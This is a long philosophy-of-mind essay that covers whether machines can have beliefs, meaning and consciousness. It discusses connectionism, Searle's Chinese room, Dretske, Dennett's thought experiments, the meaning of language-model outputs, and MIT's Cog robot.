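Fodor and Dennett both thought that people have beliefs. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if human memory works like certain neural networks, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues start from what folk psychology assumes about beliefs. It allows that a man called Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train back. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and folk psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one did. It therefore treats beliefs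 as separate states with definite contents, so that one can cause a conclusion while another plays no part. They call this assumption propositional modularity.

They then trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. It has sixteen input units, four "hidden" units in the middle and one output unit. They encoded each sentence as sixteen digits, the first eight for the animal and the rest for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. A standard learning procedure adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

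Network A evidently stores the information that dogs have fur, but not in any particular part. Many connections and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about dogs' fur helped to produce the answer about cats' legs. They trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differ in many places, but no single difference can be identified as the extra belief.

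In folk psychology, everyone who believes that dogs have fur is alike in a way that matters for psychology. Countless networks with different connection strengths could store that information, but Ramsey and colleagues say that those networks share no feature that a theory of networks could use in its laws. If human memory is like this, they argue, beliefs do not exist, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that chemists once thought was heat.

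### Four replies

Separate beliefs might still be hidden in a network's numbers. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a similar hidden arrangement in their networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they leave it to their critics to find it. Researchers can now search far larger networks, and Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that language models work partly through representations, not only by looking up memorised material. But a network could represent dogs and fur without having a separate state for the belief that dogs have fur.

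Other critics identify the belief with the activity of the hidden units, whose values are 21, 75, 73 and 12 when Network A processes "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues object that people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials while thinking about something else, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but all its tendencies depend on the same connections, so it is unclear how one could have an effect while another had none, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

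Radu Bogdan denies that folk psychology makes any assumption about how the mind is built. He regards it as a social practice of gathering and sharing information about other people, and thinks it would survive almost any discovery about the brain. Ramsey and colleagues disagree, and give the example of Alice, who wants to send e-mail and to see her research assistant, and could do both at her office. People readily say that she went because of the assistant and that the e-mail had nothing to do with it.

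Dennett's approach offers a way to explain that remark without separate inner states. An interpreter can look at what else Alice does. She may turn back on hearing that her assistant is ill, or spend the day at the office and never open her e-mail. Asking whether she would have gone without an assistant to see won't help, because she might have gone anyway to send the e-mail. If enough facts about her behaviour favour one explanation, the interpreter can say which desire moved her. Sometimes the facts won't favour either, and the interpreter must then accept that neither desire was the real reason, which many people will find harder to believe.

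Frances Egan gives a more general reply in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. Quantum physics doesn't include tables or chairs, but that doesn't show there are none. Similarly, a theory of networks may leave out beliefs without showing that they don't exist. Much depends on how wrong people can be about a thing and still be talking about it. William Lycan thought people could be wrong about most of what they say about belief and still be talking about it. Ramsey and colleagues reply that on such a generous view, phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, would turn out to be oxygen. They admit there is no precise rule for such cases.

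Their conclusion about people also depends on whether human memory works like Network A, and they don't claim that it does. If someone tells Henry where his keys are, he will remember it, but Network A would need retraining to learn one new fact. The question is more direct for machines, because engineers can build a network that stores information the way Network A does, whether or not brains do.

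### What would count as the right kind of inside?

Suppose an airline's booking system stops selling seats on flight 12, and its engineers want to know whether it believes the flight is full. Fodor would have them look for an inner symbol with one part that represents the flight and another that represents being full. The system should use the same parts in other thoughts, such as the thought that flight 12 is late, and the whole symbol should help cause the system to refuse bookings.

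Ramsey and colleagues accept that a diagram-like network, with a separate node for each fact, fits folk psychology, so they would not require the engineers to find a stored sentence. The engineers would need to find a state they could remove without disturbing the system's other information, and be able to tell whether it was active when the system turned a particular customer away.

Dennett would not mind if the engineers found nothing of the sort. *AI Wellbeing* classes his theory among those that require no particular inner structure, though in his reply to Block he excluded a lookup table whose size grows explosively. He would want the engineers to check that the system's workings will keep its behaviour sensible in new situations, for example when a passenger cancels and a seat becomes free. Block would also exclude the table, but he admitted that he couldn't say what kind of "richness"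 a system needs instead. Pelczar would not require the engineers to look inside the machine.

Anyone who found Fodor's symbol would still have to explain what makes it stand for flight 12. In another company's computer, the same marks could record that warehouse 12 is full, and the routine that matches their shapes would run exactly the same way.

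## Does a machine's meaning belong to it or to the people who made it?

The mark for flight 12 in an airline's computer seems to stand for that flight only because the airline uses the computer to sell seats. If that is the whole explanation, the mark has only derived intentionality, meaning that it is about something because its makers and users treat it that way, as they do the words on a departures board. A passenger's belief that flight 12 is full seems different, because nobody has to interpret it for it to be about the flight. Philosophers call this original intentionality. Many who deny that machines have beliefs think that everything in a computer has only derived intentionality.

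### The Chinese room

Searle gave the best-known argument for this view in 1980. He argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't because it had general information about restaurants.

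Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines running the program by hand. He sits in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to hand back. The people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", and what he hands back "answers". With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and has no idea what the Chinese ones are about.

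His argument has three premises:

1. Running a program means handling symbols according to their shapes alone.
2. A person could run any program for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. If running a program were enough for understanding, anyone who ran it would understand.

It follows that running a program is never enough for understanding. Searle draws the same conclusion about belief and every other state with intentionality.

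Searle held that brains are machines and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think. He allowed that a different chemistry might also produce thought, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He denied only that running a program could be enough to make something think.

Searle also granted that the program's answers might be perfect, so better chatbots can't refute him. Some of his admirers overlook this concession. Dennett (1993), in *Living on the Edge*, observes that Searle's argument doesn't support people who think only a soul could produce such answers.

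### Could something else in the room understand?

Defenders of the systems reply reject the third premise. They argue that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle says he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

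A defender can say that the man's head now holds two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this unbelievable, because the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He adds that if suitable inputs and outputs were enough for understanding, we would have to say that stomachs understand, since someone could describe digestion as information processing.

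Even if the man memorises the rules, he might carry out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. In the same way, a laptop can run a program that imitates an old games console, and the imitation console can run a chess game. The game contains the rules of chess, but the program that imitates the console doesn't. This comparison shows only that Searle's third premise could be false. Someone who thinks that the process does understand still has to give a reason.

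Dennett thinks the example works by getting readers to imagine too simple a case. They picture a man with some slips of paper, but a program that could discuss a joke intelligently might need billions of steps. Once readers remember this, he argues, it is no longer obvious that nothing in the system understands, though he says this doesn't prove that something does.

Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. Searle notes that this concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He imagines himself in the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

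Others propose a program that copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes whose connections match those in the brain. He says neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the network copies only the pattern of the firing and not the brain's power to produce understanding.

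This answer is harder to accept than the others. If the full pattern isn't enough, something else about the brain must matter, and Searle doesn't identify it. He argues that it must be some causal power, because brains produce understanding and programs alone do not. A reader who isn't already convinced that programs alone can't produce understanding has little reason to believe in this power.

When critics imagined one robot that combined all these proposals and behaved just like a person, Searle agreed that it would be rational to credit it with intentionality, but only until we learned that it ran on a formal program. After that we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He thought we keep ascribing beliefs to dogs because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

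### Borrowed meaning and as-if meaning

People say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle thought we talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally extend our own intentionality to them. He regarded the door's knowledge as a metaphor, or as-if intentionality, unlike the intrinsic intentionality of a person who knows something.

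As-if intentionality differs from the derived kind. The words on a departures board really mean that a flight is full, but only because people give them that meaning. The door doesn't know anything, even in a borrowed way. On Searle's view, a booking program's record of a full flight has a real but borrowed meaning, whereas its belief that the flight is full is only as-if. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that, on the view known as weak AI, even a computer's calculation is only as-if calculation.

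### Dretske's dog

Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that computers lack something essential to thought, but he was more specific about what they lack. In "Machines and the Mental" (1985), he argued that for a machine to think, its symbols must mean something independently of what people use them to communicate, and this meaning must help explain what the machine does. If a symbol's meaning exists only for the users, it is irrelevant to the machine's behaviour.

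Dretske's main example was a dog that the police have trained to wag its tail when it smells marijuana. The smell produces a state in the dog's brain, and that state makes the tail wag. Dretske denied that the dog believes marijuana is nearby, because although the state means that marijuana is present, this meaning doesn't help cause the wagging. When Dretske smells marijuana himself and wags a finger, he does so because of what his inner state means.

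Dretske explained how a meaning could cause something by comparing it to the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball, which can tip a balance although it is not a third object on the scales. He also described someone who has learned that a ringing doorbell goes with a visitor at the door. That correlation gives the ring its meaning, and exposure to the correlation has changed how the listener's brain handles the sound, so the meaning helps to explain why the listener gets up.

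Beckermann (1989), in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, objects that the doorbell example applies to dogs too. He imagines a dog called Hasso who has learned that a bell means a full bowl in the kitchen. One day his owner decides to ring the bell only when it is raining. The bell now means something else, but Hasso still runs to the kitchen. Beckermann concludes that Hasso is moved by the meaning he associates with the bell, not the meaning it has. The same is true of people. If meaning alone could move someone, she would run from a fire warning even in a language she had never learned.

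Dretske could reply that the past correlation still explains Hasso's behaviour, because it made his brain respond to the bell as it does. But this reply depends on Hasso having learned, and machines can learn too. Beckermann sees no obstacle in principle to a machine that enters a certain state when it perceives a full bowl and then learns to enter the same state when it hears a bell. Dretske told Dennett in a letter that an artefact could acquire original intentionality, though it could not have it when first made.

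An ordinary booking program fails this test. It blocks sales on a flight marked "full" because a programmer wrote that rule, and the link between the mark and full planes affected the program only because the programmer knew about it. A program that had learned from experience which signs go with full planes would have a better claim to meanings of its own.

### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett replied to both Searle and Dretske in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). He begins with an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a state Dennett calls Q, and so can a metal slug of the right size and weight. We call the machine's response to the slug a mistake, but only because its designers and owners wanted it to detect quarters. The laws of physics don't make it a quarter-detector rather than a detector of quarters and slugs.

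Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboas that American mints had struck from the same stock as US quarters, and vending machines can't distinguish the two coins. Nothing inside the machine has changed, and it accepts quarter-balboas by going into the same physical state as before. But that state now means that a quarter-balboa is present, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

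Dennett asks when the change in meaning took place. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose the machine for its ability to detect balboas, the machine identified its first balboa correctly. If the machine reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa meant nothing, though people might soon put the machine to use. Dennett expected his opponents to agree, since they think talk about what a vending machine perceives is only a convenient metaphor.

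Believers in original intentionality disagree with Dennett about people. Dennett imagines that Jones wakes on a planet with no horses, only "schmorses", which look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, does he believe he is seeing a horse or a schmorse? Believers in original intentionality think there must be a fact about this, however hard it is to discover. Dennett thinks the question is like the one about the first coin in Panama. In his view, we should ask what function Jones's state serves, and there is no answer if the function doesn't settle it.

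### The robot that protects a sleeper

To show why people are like the vending machine, Dennett tells a second story. Someone wants to see the 25th century and has herself frozen until 2401. Her capsule needs energy and protection for over four hundred years, and she can't count on her descendants, so she builds a robot to carry it. The robot has to find fuel, anticipate dangers, and decide when to cooperate with other robots protecting other sleepers. She can't guide it while she is asleep, so it has to form its own plans. Some may take a century, and some may be bad for her. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission.

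Dennett argues that anyone who thinks artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that this robot doesn't really plan or decide anything, because all its purposes come from its owner's wish to survive. But according to the biologist Richard Dawkins, human beings are survival machines too. Natural selection shaped us in ways that preserved our genes, which can't plan for themselves, and we can pursue projects that do the genes no good. Dennett concludes that if the robot's intentionality is derived because of its origin, ours is too.

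Genes have no thoughts that we could borrow. Dennett replies that natural selection can favour a feature for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound, so a heart is for pumping, although nobody intended it. Dennett thinks borrowed purposes ultimately come from natural selection, which understands nothing.

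Dennett accepts two consequences that many people find unwelcome. We have no special authority about what our own thoughts mean, and sometimes there is no fact about what they mean. For example, a frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. If the signal from its eye means "fly", the frog has made a mistake, but if it means "small dark moving thing", it hasn't. When facts about what the signal is for support both readings, Dennett thinks nothing deeper could settle which is right.

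### Where Searle would disagree

Searle can reject the argument at its first step, because he doesn't hold that artefacts have only derived intentionality. He thinks the robot has no thoughts if it merely runs a program. If its builder gave it the causal powers of a brain, he thinks its thoughts are its own, whatever she built it for. Similarly, a couple may have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, but the child's beliefs about the farm don't get their meaning from her parents' purpose.

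Searle can also object to the word "derived". The departures board gets its meaning from people who have beliefs. Natural selection has no beliefs, as Dennett insists, so it has no meaning to pass on. By Searle's standards, its "choices" are only as-if choices, and real meaning can't come from a metaphor. Dennett would answer that a heart's function is real enough to explain why hearts exist. That is a good answer about functions, but it doesn't show that a function is a meaning.

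So the argument doesn't refute Searle, but it does refute the common inference that a machine's meaning must belong to the people who made it because they made it for their own purposes. Searle has to rely instead on causal powers he hasn't described, and these must distinguish people from a robot that plans, learns from its errors and reports on its own inner states.

According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's course notes *Robot Intentionality III*, Searle later added another objection, that even syntax, the arrangement of symbols, is something observers read into a machine and not part of its physics. If he is right, a robot's program depends on the observer too and can't explain what the robot does. But an observer can't read just any program into a machine, at least not without an enormous codebook of the kind that Millhouse's test excludes.

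### Grounding and selection

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) tries to specify what would make a symbol's meaning the system's own. He compares the man in Searle's Chinese room to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more symbols. Harnad argues that for its symbols to have meaning of their own, a system must connect some of them to the world without using other symbols.

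*The Symbol Grounding Problem* proposes grounding symbols in two kinds of representation. Iconic representations are copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses. Categorical representations are detectors, some innate and some learned, that pick out the features shared by everything in a category, such as planes. The system names these categories and combines the names to form further symbols. A robot that could already recognise planes and floats could then learn what "seaplane" means from a definition.

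Harnad's design differs from putting a camera on Searle's robot, where the camera's signals reached the man as arbitrary symbols and he handled them like any others. In Harnad's design, the sensory representations also govern what happens to the symbols, so no part of the system handles them by their arbitrary shapes alone. Searle could answer that a computer might run the detectors too, and that a man could do their arithmetic without knowing the numbers came from a camera. That is true, but the man's ignorance counts against the system only if the systems reply is wrong.

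Grounding doesn't yet explain how a system could be wrong. If a detector responds to both planes and large kites, we need a reason to say that it mistakes kites for planes. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan quotes Dretske's later view that a system has "something approximating meaning" only if it can get things wrong.

Ruth Millikan's account, which Dennett draws on, explains error by the history of selection. A thing's proper function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why it exists. The frog's signal is mistaken when a pellet causes it, because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive and catching pellets did not. Machines can have a similar history. Training keeps the settings that reduce a network's errors, so some of the network's internal states may have functions that no engineer thought of.

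It is hard to say what those functions are in a language model. Suppose a model has a state that becomes active when it processes a report that a flight is full. Training on text would have kept this state because it helped the model predict what people write about full flights. The state might therefore be about flights or only about sentences, much as the frog's signal might be about flies or dark spots. The case for flights would be stronger if developers trained the model further as a booking agent and kept the settings that led to successful bookings, because the availability of real seats would then have affected which states training kept. Developers would still have chosen what counted as success, which leaves open whether goals that people supply can be a machine's own.

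### Do a language model's sentences mean anything?

The dispute now extends to what language models write. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone uses them with suitable intentions. They claim that language models have no such intentions and that their output is therefore meaningless.

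To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her listeners therefore have every reason to think she is talking about sports equipment, and on that interpretation her remark is true. But most people would judge that she has said something false, so her intention must determine what she said.

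Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the meaning of words without such double meanings also depends on the speaker's intentions. A word is only a sound or a mark, and it could belong to any number of possible languages. "Boot" refers to footwear in Canadian English and may refer to the luggage space of a car in British English, so the meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which variety the speaker intends to use. But speakers can't mean whatever they like. In Toronto, Sita can't use the sentence to talk about a car if she has no reason to think that anyone there will understand her.

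To support the second premise, they argue that language models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. They also think that models' training and ways of processing information don't give them the attitudes that meaning requires. They accept that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the output. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that such text seems to come from a mind because of "linguistic pareidolia", which it compares to seeing faces in clouds.

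The claim about text alone doesn't apply to models that also train on images, or to agents that act through tools. The argument also can't establish that language models lack beliefs and desires, because one of its premises is that they lack the relevant intentions.

The first premise is also open to question. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe a page of a biography of Shakespeare that blows into a faulty photocopier. Nobody intends to make the copy, but the name on it still refers to Shakespeare because it traces back to a name the biographer wrote. They call this derivative meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a similar case, in which Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, but they think people rarely use words this way.

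Language models can produce sentences that aren't in their data, so Lederman and Mahowald ask how a new sentence could borrow its meaning. They first consider a program that picks single words at random from its data. Each word would keep its meaning, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would be meaningless. A second program takes that sentence from its data and swaps one name for another. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a human sentence. A language model could borrow meaning in a similar way if its training made it reliably reproduce whatever makes human sentences intelligible. Its output could then be meaningful even if the model had no beliefs or intentions, as Alison Gopnik's comparison of language models to libraries and printing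 presses suggests.

### A name that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald think this account fails when a model invents a name for something new. Suppose an airline's language agent works out a cheap route through three small airports, calls it "the Marrow Loop", and uses the name correctly from then on. The name can't get its reference from the training data, because nobody there used it for that route. When a person coins a name, her intention to use it for a particular thing explains what it refers to. If the agent had beliefs, desires and intentions, the same explanation would work for the agent.

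They claim only that if interpretivism is true, and a system therefore has attitudes when these explain its behaviour well, then new names are evidence that language models have such attitudes. This wouldn't imply that the models are conscious or intelligent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reason in the opposite direction, from the agent's lack of intentions to the conclusion that "the Marrow Loop" refers to nothing.

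A new name isn't always evidence of attitudes. A backup program may label each file with the date and time. Each label is new and refers to its file, but a programmer's rule fully explains this. Nobody wrote a rule for naming the route the Marrow Loop, but a traveller who reads about it and starts using the name might be the one who gives it a reference.

This explanation would not apply if no person ever saw the name. The agent might use the name only in its own notes, look up the route a week later, book the right flights, and correct another agent that had used the name for a different route. An interpretivist would then have good reason to say that the agent meant the route by the name. Searle would answer that he could do all of this from inside the room by following rules for symbols he didn't understand.

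## Could a robot be conscious, and can the question be set aside?

A language agent might book flights between the same three airports for months and feel nothing when one of them closes. If Galen Strawson is right that wanting requires consciousness, the agent never wanted to book those flights. Dennett explained belief and desire without mentioning experience, and treated whether a machine could have experience as a separate question. In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), he addressed sceptics who might accept that machines can think but not that they can feel.

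### A program for pain

Dennett imagines trying to satisfy such a sceptic. A programmer writes a simulation of pain, and someone types in that an anvil has fallen two feet onto a man's left foot. The computer prints that he is hopping on his right foot and screaming. The sceptic complains that this covers only outward behaviour, so the programmer adds nerve signals, distraction and memory, and then a description of the pain itself, which starts as a dull pressure and builds to stabbing anguish. The sceptic still objects that nothing in the computer hurts. Dennett replies that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anyone wet either, and that this is not a flaw in the simulation.

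The sceptic must therefore want a machine that has pain rather than one that describes it. Dennett imagines using the program to control a robot that trembles, whimpers, dodges falling objects and reports where it hurts. A light labelled "dull throb" comes on whenever a person in the robot's situation would feel one. The sceptic protests that a labelled light is not a throb. Dennett answers that the sceptic accepted titanium legs and a typewriter for a voice, and asks why a substitute for the throb is unacceptable.

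Perhaps only creatures with soft flesh that can die can have pain. Pain may be like Château Latour, which is real only if it comes from one particular place, rather than like vodka, which anyone can make anywhere. Dennett agrees that the ordinary notion of pain partly depends on origin in this way, and that it also involves what people owe one another. But he doubts that this is what bothers the sceptic, who thinks his own pain would be just as real whatever his origin and still can't imagine a robot in pain.

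### Why no machine could fit the ordinary notion

Dennett then argues that the ordinary notion of pain contradicts itself. People assume that pain is awful by nature and that nobody can be wrong about whether she is in pain. But some patients on morphine say their pain is as intense as ever and they no longer mind it. If such a patient can't be wrong, she is in pain, and if pain is always awful, her experience is awful, yet she says it isn't. Someone could save both assumptions by claiming that she only seems to believe she is in pain, but then none of us could be sure what we believe about our own pains.

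If the notion of pain is inconsistent, no theory can be true to all of it, and no engineer can build a robot that fits it. By the same reasoning, no human being has ever been in pain, which Dennett calls outrageous. People escape this conclusion only by insisting that an acceptable theory must count normal human beings as having pain, and nobody insists on this for robots. Dennett recommends giving up the idea that pain has essential features and letting the word refer to whatever states brain scientists find that normally produce pain's normal effects. An engineer could then, in principle, build a robot with such states. Many people might still say that its pain was pain in name only, but Dennett thought that in the meantime "thoughtful people would refrain from kicking such a robot".

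The medical evidence is more complicated than he suggested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, patients who have had lobotomies or take morphine still react normally to a pinprick, and they probably find their lasting pain unpleasant without caring about it. The clearest cases are people with pain asymbolia, who recognise cuts and burns as painful but show no distress. Several critics also deny that pain, as ordinarily understood, is awful by definition. If it is only normally awful, asymbolia is a surprising discovery about pain and involves no contradiction.

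The critics are probably right about the word "pain", but their reply doesn't help the sceptic much. If some people's pains lack a feature that everyone thought essential, a robot's failure to match all our intuitions about pain is weak evidence that it feels nothing. Dennett still needed a positive reason to think that a robot could be conscious.

### Four reasons for saying it is impossible

Dennett gave that reason in the opening sentence of *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds* (1994). Human beings are conscious, and "we are a sort of robot ourselves", by which he meant self-controlling, self-maintaining physical mechanisms designed by natural selection. He doubted that anyone would build a conscious robot, but only because it would cost too much. Nobody will ever assemble a gall bladder from single atoms either, although a gall bladder is just an assembly of atoms. He then considered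 four reasons for thinking that a conscious robot is impossible.

Dualists say consciousness requires an immaterial mind, which a robot wouldn't have. Dennett replied that science has explained every other phenomenon that once seemed supernatural. For example, the Greek philosopher Thales thought a magnet had a soul, but physicists now understand magnetism very well. Dualists also have to explain how an immaterial mind could affect a brain, and why the brain would be the only physical object in contact with another realm. Dennett suspected that they mainly wanted to protect the mind from scientific investigation.

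Other people accept that the mind is physical but think that only organic matter can be conscious. Dennett pointed out that biochemists have explained the powers of organic compounds mechanically, so engineers should be able to reproduce them in other materials. He allowed that living tissue may be so fast and compact that no other material could do some necessary job in the space available. In that case robot builders could use artificial tissue, which would be cheating only if the project were a contest with rules about permitted materials.

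A further objection is that conscious beings must be born, not manufactured. Dennett compared this to believing that a perfect copy of a wine is worse because it comes from the wrong estate. The law may have good reasons to protect the estate's name, but the two wines taste the same. Likewise, an atom-for-atom copy of a person might have no right to that person's house, but Dennett thought it absurd to say that the copy would feel nothing. He did see a practical truth behind the objection. It might be far too much work to design an adult robot's mind by hand, and much easier to build an infant that could learn. He compared this to filming *Schindler's List* with actors, which is much easier than having animators produce every frame on a computer, even though that is possible in principle.

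The last objection is that robots will always be too simple to be conscious. A human body contains trillions of molecular parts, and if consciousness needed all of them, nobody could afford to build a conscious robot. Dennett called this objection "scientifically boring", because it would mean that only size sets consciousness apart. He also thought it was probably false, since simple artificial parts can often do the work of complicated natural ones.

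### Replacing a brain one part at a time

Artificial heart valves work well, though they are far simpler than natural ones. Dennett expected artificial eyes and ears to follow, and nobody would refuse to call a device an eye just because it focused slowly. If engineers can replace an eye, he asked, why not the optic nerve, then the next part in, and so on through the whole brain? Some abilities would suffer, so the result might be a crude kind of consciousness, but he saw no reason to think any part was irreplaceable.

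This argument assumes that consciousness depends only on what the parts do, just as anything that lets blood through in one direction works as a heart valve. Searle denied that consciousness is like this. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he imagined a patient whose doctors gradually replace his brain with silicon chips. In one version, the patient's experience shrinks away while his behaviour stays the same. He is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object.

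Chalmers, who disagrees with Dennett about almost everything else in the study of consciousness, gave a reply that supports him here. Suppose each chip does exactly what the nerve cell it replaced did, and halfway through the operation the patient's experience of bright red has faded to dull pink. She would still sincerely judge that she sees bright red, because her brain would work just as it did before. She would be alert and rational but completely wrong about her own experience. Chalmers admits this is conceivable but finds it very hard to believe, so he expects a silicon brain with the right organisation to be conscious. The argument requires chips that match the cells in every relevant way, so it does not apply to the crude substitutes Dennett had in mind.

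### A robot with a childhood

Dennett found it more interesting to build a robot than to keep arguing about what was possible. He had joined a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led by Rodney Brooks and Lynn Andrea Stein, that began work on a humanoid robot called Cog in 1993. Brooks's earlier robots had resembled insects, but according to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, inspired him to try something closer to a person.

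Cog was a life-sized torso on a stand, with two arms, a movable head, and camera eyes that could shift their gaze about three times a second, a little slower than human eyes. Its brain was roughly equivalent to 64 Macintosh computers working in parallel. The team planned to give it a long infancy, in which it would learn by handling objects and dealing with people, including untrained visitors who might spend hours teaching it. The team could build what one version of Cog learned into the next version.

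To learn as an infant does, Cog needed some equipment from the start. The designers gave it alarm signals to stop it from punching itself in the eye, and planned a sensitive skin over the protruding motors at its elbows. A gentle touch and a harmful blow would send the same kind of signal along the wires, but the central system would respond to them differently. Cog would pick out faces as especially interesting and try to keep its "mother", one of the graduate students, from turning away. Dennett said that Cog should be as human as possible in its wants and fears. He added that readers who disliked such words could speak of "preference-functions" instead, much as he had once let readers call a chess computer's beliefs "belief-analogues".

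In *The practical requirements for making a conscious robot*, Dennett (1994) states that the team did not aim to make a conscious robot. They wanted one that could look after itself, deal with people in real time, and tell its designers things about itself that they would otherwise struggle to find out. Dennett thought that building it would show which problems were really hard, whether or not anyone settled the question of consciousness. A team working only with simulations can overlook difficulties such as motor noise that drowns out a robot's hearing.

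### Could anything matter to it?

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in 1985 that nothing could matter to an artificial intelligence. He was writing about traditional programs, which manipulate symbols and have no bodies to take care of. Dennett asked whether Haugeland would say the same of Cog, whose makers were designing it to be responsible for its own welfare. Something would "bother" Cog if it frustrated the preferences Cog started with, and "please" Cog if it satisfied them.

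Dennett asked what grounds a sceptic would have for calling this imitation pleasure and pain. He granted that Cog's pains might be crude, "cartoon" pains, but thought the same might be true of a clam's or a housefly's. In his view, the reasons for saying that things matter to Cog are exactly parallel to those for saying that they matter to people and animals, so sceptics have to show what is missing.

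The parallel between Cog and a fly is inexact, because a fly's nervous system shares an evolutionary origin with ours and nobody designed its behaviour to win our sympathy. The team designed Cog partly so that people would respond to it, and Ziff had warned that a robot's behaviour may show only what its maker chose. That warning applies more to some of Cog's features than to others. If the team had made Cog sigh when a visitor left, the sigh would be evidence of what the team chose. But the alarm in its elbow helps keep Cog from breaking its own motors, whether or not anyone is watching, so it is reasonable to say that Cog has something like an aversion to bumping its elbow. Dennett's shift in the burden of proof doesn't settle whether the bump also hurts.

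### Taking a robot's word for it

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that if a robot were really conscious, people would have to be ready to believe what it told them about its own inner states. Dennett thought this might well happen with Cog. The team could record everything in its circuits, but the recordings would be about as hard to interpret as brain scans. Cog would also keep changing its own design as it learned, so its makers could no longer rely on knowing what each part was for. He predicted that if Cog ever learned to hold a proper conversation, its own account of what it was doing and feeling would rival anything on the monitors as a source of information.

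John Cornwell pressed Dennett on this at the Royal Society. Dennett answered with an example. Suppose the team sets Cog up to say "it's green" in a certain state, and after much learning Cog says so in a state that is only roughly similar. The words may have changed their meaning, and Cog may be the best source for what they now mean. Dennett called this "a sort of limited incorrigibility". In 1978 he had rejected unlimited incorrigibility, arguing that people can be wrong about whether they are in pain.

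A robot could be the best authority on its own workings without feeling anything. Dennett's prediction therefore supports only part of what Lucas asked for. It gives us a reason to believe Cog's reports that its left arm is overloaded, or even that it wants to stop. A report that its arm aches is harder to assess, because Cog would have learned the word "aches" from people who use it for their own sensations.

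### What Cog learned to do

Nobody could test the prediction, because Cog never learned to converse. It did learn several skills the team had hoped for. *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005) reports that Cog learned to tell its own arm from other moving things by moving the arm and checking which motion on camera matched the signals from its joints. It could find an object's edges by tapping the object and watching which part of the picture moved. It learned which way an object would roll, and could copy what a person had done with the object. An operator could teach it names for things.

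Cog had what Brooks calls "a simulated pain model". When a joint reached the limit of its movement, the model changed the reflex that had moved it there, so that Cog would avoid damaging itself and stay balanced. The model does one of the jobs that pain does in people, but it is far simpler than the robot Dennett imagined in 1978, and few people would worry about hurting Cog.

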